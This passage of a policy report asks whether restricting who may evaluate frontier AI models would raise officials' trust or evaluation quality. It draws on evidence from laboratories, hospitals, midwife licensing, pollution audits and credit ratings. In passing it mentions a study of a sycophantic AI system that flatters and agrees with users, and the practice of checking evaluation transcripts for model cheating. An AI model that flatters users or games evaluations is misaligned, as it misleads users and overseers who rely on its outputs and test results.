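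The same government officials would give up 6.4 points for a study done in their own country. They would give up an estimated 3.8 points for a randomised experiment over an observational study, but this estimate was not statistically significant. Staff of international organisations would give up 5.8 points for a randomised experiment, a statistically significant result. The two groups may not really differ, since Vivalt and colleagues found few significant differences between them. People who attend a workshop on evaluation probably care more about method than most officials do.

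A local expert's recommendation carries information as well as prestige, because the expert may know why a programme that worked in Kenya would fail in Peru. An evaluator inside Anthropic may similarly know things that don't appear in the published report, so an official may have good reason to give that evaluator's judgment extra weight. But the officials in Vivalt and colleagues' study gave up several points of measured benefit for an expert's recommendation without being told how accurate the expert had been in the past.

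### Believing a source and acting on it

Excess trust does harm when it affects decisions, but a more credible source may not have more influence on them. Doberstein didn't ask the analysts what they would advise a minister to do. In experiments that measured opinions of both the source and the policy, the two often didn't change together.

For *Unreliable yet influential?*, Cruz surveyed about 300 Chilean politicians in 2022, from local councillors to members of Congress. To encourage frank answers, Cruz asked how a politician like them would rate various sources. Academics and a government agency averaged 5.5 out of 7 for credibility, compared with 4.3 for interest groups. The association of private banks scored 3.6.

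The politicians then read short briefs on housing, nuclear energy and bank regulation. Each brief gave the benefits and costs of a policy, and Cruz varied only the source credited with pointing out the costs. The source made no statistically significant difference to support in any of the three experiments, although criticism from a trusted source should have lowered support more. Politicians rated the housing policy 5.5 out of 10 when the critic was an academic and 5.4 when it was an invented housing association. They rated the nuclear energy policy 3.8 when the critic was the government agency and 4.3 when it was the environmental group Oceana.

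Credibility may still have influenced the politicians in Cruz's study. The gap on nuclear energy was in the direction we would expect if credibility mattered, and a sample of 300 split between two versions could easily miss a modest effect. The critic's name was also a small detail in a short text. But the same politicians expressed clear differences in trust, which had no detectable effect on their views of the policies. Doberstein's analysts might likewise have rated the Fraser Institute low and still used its figures.

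Members of the public showed a similar pattern with text written by AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model wrote the message, another that a human policy expert did, and a third nothing about the author.

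The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). Most participants believed what they were told about the author, including 94.6% of those who saw the AI label, but they judged the messages about equally accurate whatever the label said.

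That last result seems to conflict with Doberstein's, but the labels were different. Gallegos and colleagues called both the AI and the human author experts, so they didn't compare an expert with an amateur or a neutral source with a partisan one. They also chose policies that few people had strong views on, which makes it easier for any message to persuade. Other experiments have found a penalty for AI authors. In one that *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes, people found arguments significantly less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, especially if the label called the human an expert. In another, people rated the source as less competent when they learned it was an AI, but did not think less of its advice.

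Warnings may change behaviour no more than endorsements do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI system, one that flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. Labels that disclosed the sycophancy or its effects made people trust the system slightly less, by no more than 0.18 standard deviations, and had little effect on how far they took its advice. An official warned that an evaluation has serious limitations may remember the warning and still act on the headline result.

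In *Speaking truth in power*, Bergner, Desmarais and Hird (2019) measured people's behavior rather than their stated views. A national advocacy group sent its members one of three versions of an email asking them to take part in making a regulation. Mentioning evidence from peer-reviewed journals raised participation by about 1 percentage point among general activists but lowered it by 4 to 5 points among scientific experts.

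Neither group consisted of officials, and the experts who declined to join the campaign may have doubted the evidence or just disliked seeing it used in a campaign. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that everyone reacts to a mark of quality in the same way.

### Seals on AI systems

Several researchers have tested whether certificates make people trust AI systems. These experiments are closer in subject to AI evaluation, but the participants were ordinary users, and the certificates were for systems rather than evaluators.

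de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found the strongest effects. They asked 128 people to imagine that an AI system would screen their job application. Some saw a label that certified the system as trustworthy, with an explanation of what it meant. They rated the system's competence and reliability about 0.95 points higher on a seven-point scale, and their intention to use it 1.1 points higher.

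The next experiment had 232 participants and added a label that listed the European Union's principles for trustworthy AI. The plain label raised trust in the system's competence by 2.06 points. The longer one raised it by 2.63, even though listing the principles gave people no extra evidence that the system met them.

The longer label had a much smaller effect in the third experiment, which used a sample of 846 people meant to represent the British population. It raised trust in competence by about 0.8 points, and the effect was similar for systems that screen applicants and systems that recommend music. This experiment is probably the best guide because it had the largest and most representative sample.

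It also tested whether a certificate on one system affects trust in another system without one. Participants rated two systems. Those who had seen a certificate on one trusted the other, uncertified system less than participants who had seen no certificates. Both groups knew that certificates existed and that this system had none. If officials react to evaluators in the same way, publishing a list of admitted evaluators would make them trust unlisted evaluators less, including any that are accurate.

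In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) found that a certificate from a well-known organisation had almost no effect. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing up to €100,000 through an automated adviser. One group heard nothing about the adviser's quality. Another heard that it had a certificate from TÜV, which Germans know for checking cars, and a third that a mathematical proof guaranteed it worked correctly. A fourth group got a human adviser instead.

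Average trust in the automated adviser was 3.16 out of 5 without any assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. Participants invested an average of about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000 respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, even though a mathematical proof is much stronger evidence than a certificate.

The wording may partly explain the result. Tausch and colleagues told people that the TÜV certificate covered standards and processes but did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. Anyone who took this seriously had little reason to invest more. The certificates in *Beyond Black Boxes* came with an explanation of how experts had checked the system against trustworthiness criteria, which sounds more reassuring.

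The certifier's reputation also seems to matter. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not increase trust in AI systems, but that people who trusted the institution behind a seal trusted the system more. An evaluator's admission by OpenAI might therefore impress an official who already trusts OpenAI but do little for one who doesn't. Accreditation by a government might reduce trust among people who distrust that government.

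People's trust can depend more on performance than on a certificate. Tausch and colleagues later told their participants that the adviser had either gained 10% a year for five years or lost 3% a year, and this changed trust substantially. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a company's summary of an experiment with 644 people, reports a similar result for an AI that identified bacterial infestations. Before using it, people rated their trust in the certified version at 3.53 and in the uncertified version at 3.19. After they had used it, its reliability affected their trust most. People were also more disappointed when a certified system performed badly, because they had expected more of it.

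A robo-advisor's certificate would lose its effect after one bad investment. Officials get much less feedback on whether AI evaluators' judgments are right, especially those about catastrophic risk, so an evaluator's credential could influence them for years.

### The missing experiment on evaluators

People who write about AI governance often expect outside evaluation to increase trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists greater public trust among the possible benefits of outside evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polls to argue that the public increasingly suspects companies of exaggerating their safety, and that audits can meet the demand for outside confirmation.

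In a Gallup survey, 72% of Americans said independent experts should test the safety of AI systems, compared with 48% who chose the government and 37% who said each company should test its own. But people who want independent experts may not trust an expert more for having been chosen by a company. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 56% of respondents said they did not know enough about the situation to say whom they trusted more to decide whether a model was safe, while 30% chose the US government and 14% chose Anthropic.

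No published experiment appears to have tested whether officials trust an AI evaluation more when the evaluator was admitted through a restricted process. Such an experiment would have to show officials the same report and vary only what they are told about how the evaluator was admitted. Without that evidence, the claim that restricting who may evaluate models raises officials' trust rests on analogy.

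Doberstein's results are the best analogy, because the participants were officials and the text stayed the same. They make it plausible that an official would find a report more credible if it came from an admitted evaluator than if it came from an unknown university group. But the Canadian analysts already had opinions about the University of Toronto and the Fraser Institute. Many legislators will never have heard of METR or Transluce, and may not know that most evaluators can't get the same access. The university group might even seem more credible to them, since the Canadian analysts trusted universities most.

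The analogy is weaker for decisions. The Chilean politicians' views of policies barely depended on who had criticised the policies, so a legislator who trusts METR's report more might still vote the same way. But the politicians in Cruz's study could weigh the arguments about housing for themselves. An official who reads that a model cannot automate AI research, in a report with most of the evidence redacted, has few arguments to weigh and may have to rely on who did the evaluation.

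## Accreditation and quality in laboratories, hospitals and licensed professions

Officials in other fields have relied on credentials for more than a century, so researchers have had time to check whether the holders do better work. Testing laboratories are the closest parallel to AI evaluators because they also run tests for people who usually cannot repeat them.

### Testing laboratories

A laboratory that measures lead in toys or toxins in flour can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. Assessors from an accreditation body visit the site and examine staff skills, test methods, instrument calibration and working conditions. They accredit the laboratory only for particular tests. The standard also calls for laboratories to compare their results with those of others, as *Quantitative Metrics for Performance Monitoring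 of Software Code Analysis Accredited Testing Laboratories* explains.

Accreditation gives a laboratory access to work it could not otherwise get. For example, the Environment Agency's *MCERTS performance standard for radioanalytical testing of environmental and waste waters* requires a laboratory to use accredited methods for any data it submits to the English regulator. Adams writes in *Laboratory Accreditation Benefits* that many other government bodies have similar rules. Adams, who runs a Canadian organisation that sells accreditation, also writes that accredited laboratories "consistently outperform" others in proficiency tests, but the article gives no figures, and most published comparisons contradict the claim.

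In a proficiency test, an organiser sends each laboratory a portion of the same material and scores the answers against a value it has already established. A common score is:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the established value, and σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. Suppose a flour sample contains 100 micrograms of a toxin per kilogram and σ is 20. A laboratory that reports 130 scores 1.5, which is satisfactory. One that reports 170 scores 3.5 and fails, because organisers usually treat anything beyond 3 as unsatisfactory.

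Mathieson, Wood and colleagues (2008), in *The relationship between accreditation status and performance in a proficiency test*, compared accredited and unaccredited methods in a proficiency testing scheme for food laboratories. They drew 50 combinations of substance and test material at random from the scheme's 2006 reports. After excluding outliers (results far from all the others), they found no difference between the two groups. But outliers were about twice as common among the unaccredited results.

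That second finding could matter a great deal to someone relying on a single report. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of results from accredited laboratories and 6% from unaccredited ones were badly wrong. Choosing an accredited laboratory would then halve the risk of a serious mistake, but it would also exclude many laboratories whose results were just as good, since 94% of the unaccredited results would be sound.

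*Considerations on the efficacy of accreditation and laboratory performance*, a review of the wider literature by Steel and Turner of NIST, found that most studies reported little or no benefit from accreditation. One of these covered four proficiency schemes, including clinical chemistry, and others covered zinc in blood serum and cadmium in water. Only one study, from 2004, found a strong positive effect. More recently, *Results of the joint IAEA/EEAE Intercomparison exercise on radioanalytical characterization* compared laboratories that measured natural radioactivity in two materials. Accredited and unaccredited laboratories came equally close to the right values, but more of the unaccredited laboratories' results were acceptably precise (71% compared with 54% for one material, and 64% compared with 55% for the other).

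None of these studies assigned accreditation at random. Better laboratories are probably more likely to seek it, which should make accreditation look more effective than it is and makes the weak results more striking. But the unaccredited laboratories that enter proficiency tests are unlikely to be typical, which biases the comparison the other way. *Organisation of Multi-Mycotoxin Proficiency Tests*, which found good results with both accredited and unaccredited methods in tests for fungal toxins, suggests that many unaccredited laboratories already follow the standard and may be preparing to apply. The standard could therefore have improved work at all the laboratories while leaving accreditation a poor guide to which ones do good work.

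Proficiency tests may also hide differences in performance. Laboratories usually know which sample is the test. According to *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, some analyse it several times and report the average, although they would analyse a customer's sample only once. Averaging four independent measurements halves the random error, so a sloppy laboratory can look much more careful than it is. Other laboratories reportedly stop their normal work to concentrate on the test. A test can also be too easy. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* argues that a proficiency test must be able to separate the best performers from the worst, which it cannot do if nearly everyone gets nearly every item right.

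Steel and Turner suggest several reasons why accreditation might have so little effect. Assessors and laboratory staff belong to a small community and often know each other. Laboratories' fees pay the assessors' salaries, and a laboratory that finds one accreditation body too strict can go to another. Losing accreditation can put a laboratory out of business, so an assessor may hesitate to withdraw it. Steel and Turner want accreditation to depend more on measured performance and less on management procedures.

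Some authorities already require laboratories to achieve a measured result. The Washington State Department of Ecology requires acceptable proficiency results before it will grant or renew a laboratory's accreditation, according to its *Proficiency test providers*. American clinical laboratories face a similar rule. Under the 2009 version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart H--Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories*, an overall score below 80% in bacteriology was unsatisfactory. Steel and Turner cite one assessment that judged that the clinical rules had improved laboratories' performance, but acknowledged that the link was hard to prove.

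A small study from Shanghai, *External Quality Assessment of Molecular Testing*, offers some support for repeated testing. It followed laboratories that test patients for a particular gene variant. Accreditation made no significant difference to their results, but experience of earlier test rounds did. All 13 experienced laboratories achieved the best score in the study's first round, compared with one of the four newcomers. Every laboratory that failed and then corrected its procedures passed the later rounds. With only four newcomers, the study cannot show whether they were worse at the gene test or just unfamiliar with the scheme.

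### Hospitals

American hospitals that want payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, must pass an inspection. They can pay a private accrediting organisation to inspect them or have a state agency do it. About three-quarters choose a private organisation, and the Joint Commission has more than 80% of that market. Many people treat its approval as a mark of high quality. Its inspectors arrive unannounced every 18 to 36 months, but they focus more on facilities and procedures than on what happens to patients.

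Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 hospitals that state agencies had inspected. They used records of more than 4.2 million Medicare admissions for 15 medical conditions and six kinds of surgery, along with separate surveys of patients' experience.

| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
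|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues made four main comparisons of deaths and readmissions, so they divided the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by four. Only the difference in medical readmissions met the stricter threshold. Patients' ratings, which they tested separately, were significantly worse at accredited hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better on deaths or readmissions than those accredited by its lesser-known competitors.

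If accreditation caused the difference in medical deaths, it would prevent one death for every 250 of these admissions, which matters more than the word "insignificant" suggests. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, so a useful benefit is possible. But hospitals chose their inspectors, and about 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 36% of the accredited ones. Lam and colleagues adjusted for size, location, teaching status and patients' illnesses, but could not adjust for everything. They expected richer hospitals to seek accreditation, which would exaggerate its benefits.

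Every hospital in the study had some kind of inspector, so the results suggest that a prestigious private credential adds little to a government inspection, not that inspection is useless.

Defenders of accreditation can point to a larger literature. Pellegrini (2019), replying to Lam and colleagues, counted 170 articles with a statistical analysis, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification. This count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and many of the studies measured whether staff followed procedures. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* found 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes, including 15 with positive effects and five with none. Some of the mortality studies compared hospitals by how closely they complied with the accreditor's standards, so they may show that well-run hospitals have fewer deaths regardless of who inspects them.

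Studies that follow the same hospitals over time avoid part of this problem. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* used time series with a comparison group and found no significant overall improvement after accreditation, although one measure of bloodstream infection fell. Deaths in hospital may have risen. This might be because accredited hospitals received sicker patients, but deaths from heart attacks rose too, which makes that explanation less convincing.

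Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared patient deaths at American hospitals during the Joint Commission's unannounced inspections with deaths at the same hospitals in the surrounding weeks. Across 1,984 hospitals, 7.03% of Medicare patients admitted during an inspection week died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks, according to Healthcare Dive. At major teaching hospitals, the rate was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in other weeks. Patients couldn't have timed their admission around an unannounced inspection, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between different hospitals. The study doesn't show what staff did differently, and its measures of infection and safety did not change significantly.

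Inspection seems to have improved care while the inspectors were in the hospital, so they saw slightly better care than patients usually get.

### The Flexner report and medical schools

In June 1910 the Carnegie Foundation published Abraham Flexner's assessment of every medical school in the United States and Canada. Some American schools did not yet require a high school diploma. Flexner wanted medical schools to require at least two years of college science and to operate as full-time, research-driven university departments. The report recommended closing all but 28 of the American schools, according to *The Effect of Flexner-Era Medical School Closures on Physician Geographic Distribution* (Schmick, 2022).

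Many states quickly published lists of schools whose diplomas they would no longer accept, as the University of Georgia's *How Modern Medicine Forgot Rural America* describes, and those schools struggled to attract students. Patients may have been harder to persuade. Andrews (2022) treats the report as a release of information about quality and finds that such information can change a market substantially but may not shift demand where patients already know and trust a provider.

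The number of medical schools had begun to fall before Flexner wrote his report. National History Day's *Public Reaction* quotes figures of 166 schools in 1904, 133 in 1910 and 76 in 1929, so more than a third of the decline had happened by the year of the report. The report therefore can't account for everything that followed the closures.

The medical school closures apparently improved patients' survival. In *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era*, Clay, Miller and colleagues (2025) estimated how strongly the closures affected each American county between 1900 and 1930, based on its distance from the closed schools, the number of doctors those schools used to produce, and the dates when they closed. Closures within 300 miles reduced the number of doctors per person by 4%, even after some doctors moved and others postponed retirement. Infant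 mortality fell by 8% and mortality among everyone else by 4%.

Clay and colleagues interpret the result to mean that having fewer doctors reduced deaths because the missing doctors would have been dangerous. The main threat to this interpretation is that counties near closing schools may have been improving for other reasons. Cleaner water and milk were saving many infants in those years, and if they reached these counties when the schools closed, the estimated effect of the closures would include some of those lives. Using distance and timing together makes such a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

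The closures also eliminated dozens of small programmes that had mainly served Black and rural communities. Flexner's requirements favoured wealthy, urban universities because laboratories and full-time professors cost money. A school that trained Black doctors for patients whom other doctors neglected could fail both requirements and still be the best available to those patients. Lower average mortality doesn't show whether those patients were better off after the closures. Losing a school also meant losing future doctors who might have served the same community for decades, and most of that effect would not appear in mortality figures up to 1930.

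### Midwives

The best evidence that an entry requirement can save lives comes from childbirth in the early twentieth century. Most American women then gave birth at home, with one doctor or midwife in charge, so researchers can more easily link the outcome to that person than they could in a modern hospital.

Doctors blamed midwives for puerperal fever, a bacterial infection that caused almost half of all deaths related to childbirth around 1900. Some wanted to abolish midwifery. Studies from the time suggest that mothers attended by doctors died more often than those attended by trained midwives, though doctors probably saw more of the difficult births. Doctors could carry the infection from their other patients, and they used forceps too readily. Their campaign, an example of what Gieryn calls boundary-work, had little factual support, but it led to laws that appear to have helped mothers.

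*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) examined the effects of midwife licensing laws from 1900 to 1940. Twenty-two states began licensing midwives during the period, and 18 of them had records of maternal deaths from both before and after. The study compared changes in those states with changes elsewhere, using 1,296 annual observations, and found that licensing reduced maternal mortality by 7% to 8%. The sample averaged 648 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births, so a fall of that size would prevent roughly 50 deaths per 100,000. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War. If they accounted for the whole improvement, deaths among their patients fell by about 18%.

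Anderson and colleagues checked whether states that licensed midwives were also improving public health in other ways. Maternal mortality wasn't already falling faster in those states before the laws took effect. A general improvement in hygiene should also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from sepsis unrelated to childbirth, but neither fell significantly when licensing began. The effect was also larger in towns, where officials enforced the laws more strictly. These checks make the result unusually convincing for a historical study, though some unrecorded local programme could still account for part of it.

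State requirements for midwives varied widely. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor when a birth went wrong. Other states required applicants to pass an exam or hold a diploma from a school of midwifery.

| What a state required | States with data | Estimated fall in maternal mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction from a nurse or health officer | 8 | 5% |
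| An exam | 5 | 5% |
| Graduation from a recognised school | 5 | 13% |

The exam had no measurable benefit beyond that of basic instruction. Graduation seems to have helped more, but the estimate is too uncertain to establish a difference. Much of the basic instruction covered what not to do and simple rules of cleanliness. This resembles the earlier example based on Leland's model, in which a low minimum standard produced most of the benefit.

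Licensing has had less effect in some other professions. Anderson and colleagues describe a study which found that US Air Force recruits who grew up in states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits. It also found evidence that the rules raised prices. The main weakness of the comparison is that states with strict and loose rules differed in other ways. Another study linked stricter rules for doctors to fewer deaths from appendicitis, but it had data for only three years, each a decade apart.

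### Where quality rose

Quality has sometimes improved where authorities checked only procedures and training, and testing applicants' performance has not always clearly improved it. Midwives in eight states got their licences after basic instruction, and fewer mothers died. Flexner judged medical schools largely by their entry standards, staff and laboratories, and closing schools seems to have reduced mortality. An exam made no visible difference for the midwives, though answering questions about childbirth is a much weaker test of performance than measuring a toxin in a sample. The case for testing performance is strongest in laboratories, because accreditation under a standard that covers staff, methods and equipment predicts ordinary accuracy poorly there. Even in laboratories, the direct evidence that performance tests improve accuracy comes mainly from small or uncontrolled studies.

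A better explanation is how bad the worst providers were. Before licensing, anyone in most states could work as a midwife, and some medical schools took students who hadn't finished high school, so a modest requirement could remove many dangerous practitioners or make them retrain. Modern hospitals all face some inspection, and unaccredited laboratories often follow the same standard as accredited ones, so providers with and without a credential are already similar. The food tests fit this explanation because the accredited laboratories differed from the others mainly in making fewer gross errors.

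The successful midwifery laws also dealt with known causes of death. Clean hands prevented infection, and a midwife who recognised a dangerous labour could send for a doctor. Much of what hospital inspectors check is less directly connected to whether a patient lives.

AI evaluation has a few basic practices comparable to hand-washing in midwifery, such as checking transcripts for cheating and giving the model a large enough token budget. A rule requiring both would resemble the midwifery laws more than OpenAI's entry checks do. Midwifery boards also licensed any applicant who met the requirements, so their success doesn't support letting a company pick a short list of evaluators.

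## Approved auditors and raters paid by those they judge

An entry test can show whether an evaluator can measure something correctly, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the evaluator will report that measurement when a client would prefer a different one. Factories, borrowers and makers of medical devices often need an approved outsider to certify them to regulators or investors, and they usually choose and pay that outsider. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no audit market in which someone other than the audited company hired the auditor, so they created such a market.

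### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat set up a system of pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each highly polluting plant hires a private audit firm every year. The firm's team visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution from the plant's drains and chimneys, and sends a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

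The rules for auditors look strict. The Board certifies audit teams and makes them renew their certification every two years. Team members need degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering. A team can audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The Board can decertify anyone who files inaccurate reports.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

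In 2009 the researchers and the Board picked about half of 473 plants at random and, for two years, changed how their auditors were chosen and paid. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random from certified firms that had volunteered. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. The researchers called these repeat measurements backchecks.

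In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed the same.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. The researchers ran backchecks at a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two systems. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it. The dust readings come from boiler chimneys.

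| | Plants that hired their own auditors | Plants in the reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| Readings for all pollutants within the limit, according to backchecks | about 56% | about 62% |

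If the backchecks were right, at least a third (29 of every 85) of the passing readings were false at plants that hired their own auditors. The reform cut the gap between auditors and backchecks from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting continued, since auditors in the reformed system still reported far too many dust readings just under the limit.

Plants had advance notice of their audits, which could explain some of the extra passes. Some plants may have turned on their filters for the day, and an honest auditor would then have recorded a lower figure than a surprise visitor did. But advance notice can't easily explain why nearly three-quarters of the dust readings fell in one narrow band. Plants in the reformed system also had advance notice, and their auditors reported far more violations.

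About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The result depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the other group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

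Truthful reports reduced pollution almost entirely at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the dirtiest plants faced the harshest penalties. When the Board's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the Board warned it of closure or ordered its utilities cut off over 70% of the time. It took such steps in under 10% of cases when a plant was less than 50% over the limit.

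### What certification could not fix

Every auditor in both groups of the Gujarat experiment had the same certificate, so its results can't be distorted by better auditors seeking certification, as the comparisons of accredited and unaccredited laboratories can. Nine firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the reformed system. When the researchers compared each firm's readings with the backchecks, they found a difference in the same direction, but the estimate was less precise.

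These firms were equally skilled at every plant, but the plants differed in who chose the firms, who paid them and whether anyone would repeat their measurements. Gujarat's entry rules tested whether auditors could do the job, but the main problem was that auditors had little reason to do it honestly. The rules may still have been useful, since uncertified auditors, whom the experiment did not include, might have done worse.

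Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though they have some hints. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Recently backchecked auditors also reported more accurately at plants outside the reform, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too. The researchers doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the money and still misreport. They also warn that, over a longer period, backcheckers might start colluding with auditors.

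The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers estimate the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They call these figures tentative, and the cost figure excludes some of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

Surprise also matters when certifiers visit. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier approved under European rules, had certified PIP's quality system. PIP paid the certifier, knew when its auditors would arrive and hid the industrial silicone beforehand. French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010. Cutting open a few implants from hospital shelves might have exposed it sooner, but stricter qualifications for certifiers probably would not have.

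American financial auditors have an overseer but still work for the companies they audit. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a non-profit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to supervise the auditors of public companies. According to Duflo and colleagues, the board decides who may perform audits, carries out investigations and sets fines. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

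The Oversight Board's inspectors mostly read an auditor's files to check whether the evidence supports the audit opinion. The backcheckers in Gujarat instead repeated the measurements at the chimney. An inspector who reads the files can catch an auditor who skipped a test, but may not notice that the client supplied false figures. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar overseer for AI auditors, and its inspectors would face the same choice between reading transcripts and rerunning the tests.

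### How credit ratings gained the force of law

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to fail to pay what it owes. Standard & Poor's grades run from AAA down to D, and a bond rated BBB- or better counts as "investment grade". Investors once paid for ratings, but since the early 1970s the main agencies have charged the companies whose bonds they rate. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it hard to sell ratings to investors who could copy them.

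Credit ratings became part of the law in 1936, when a federal banking regulator prohibited banks from buying speculative bonds and left the definition of "speculative" to the manuals of four rating companies, according to the Mercatus Center. Insurance and pension regulators later adopted similar rules. The SEC began recognising particular agencies under rules it issued in 1975. If a recognised agency gave a bond a low rating, a bank or insurer might have to hold more capital against it, and some investors couldn't own it at all.

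Official recognition therefore made the agencies credible and also helped protect their business. A pension fund might have to obey a rating it thought was wrong, whereas the analysts in Doberstein's experiments could decide for themselves that a think tank's figures were weak. A company that wanted to sell bonds to that fund had to obtain the rating, so the agencies could keep their customers even if investors stopped believing them. An SEC commissioner complained in 2008 that the system had limited competition and that three recognised firms held more than 90% of the market.

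### The failure of 2008

Banks in the early 2000s bundled thousands of home loans into securities, then bundled many of those securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Investors could hardly examine every loan, so they looked at the rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* reports that Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007. The three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations traced most of the growth to complex products like these, and concluded that the agencies had let Wall Street influence their analysis for the money.

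Mortgage defaults rose sharply from 2006, and many of the ratings proved badly wrong. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* reports that Senate investigators called inaccurate AAA ratings "a key cause of the financial crisis". They also blamed the agencies for helping to bring down the market by downgrading huge numbers of securities at once. Internal documents showed that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had ignored their own warnings about mortgages, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

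The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, found that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the credit rating agencies. They trusted the agencies too much, though the ratings weren't the only cause of the crisis. The Commission also blamed reckless borrowing, poor management and regulators who didn't use the powers they had.

The reason the ratings were wrong is less clear. The agencies trusted mathematical models too much, and could have made the same mistake even if investors had been paying them. But other evidence suggests that the agencies' financial interests affected their ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged these products more accurately than the team that dealt with the business. They also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by issuers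 with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Companies kept paying for the ratings their products needed after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a large financial reform, in 2010. The Senate panel suggested that the SEC rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings. Investors would then have known how accurate each agency had been, not just that it was officially recognized.

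### When a third rating agency grew

Becker and Milbourn's study is the best evidence against letting in more competitors as a remedy for the credit rating failures exposed in 2008. It also provides the strongest argument in any of these fields for keeping the number of evaluators small.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds when a smaller agency, Fitch, grew quickly through mergers. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how the other two agencies' ratings changed where Fitch became a serious rival and where it did not. They used data from 1995 to 2006 and measured rating quality in three ways.

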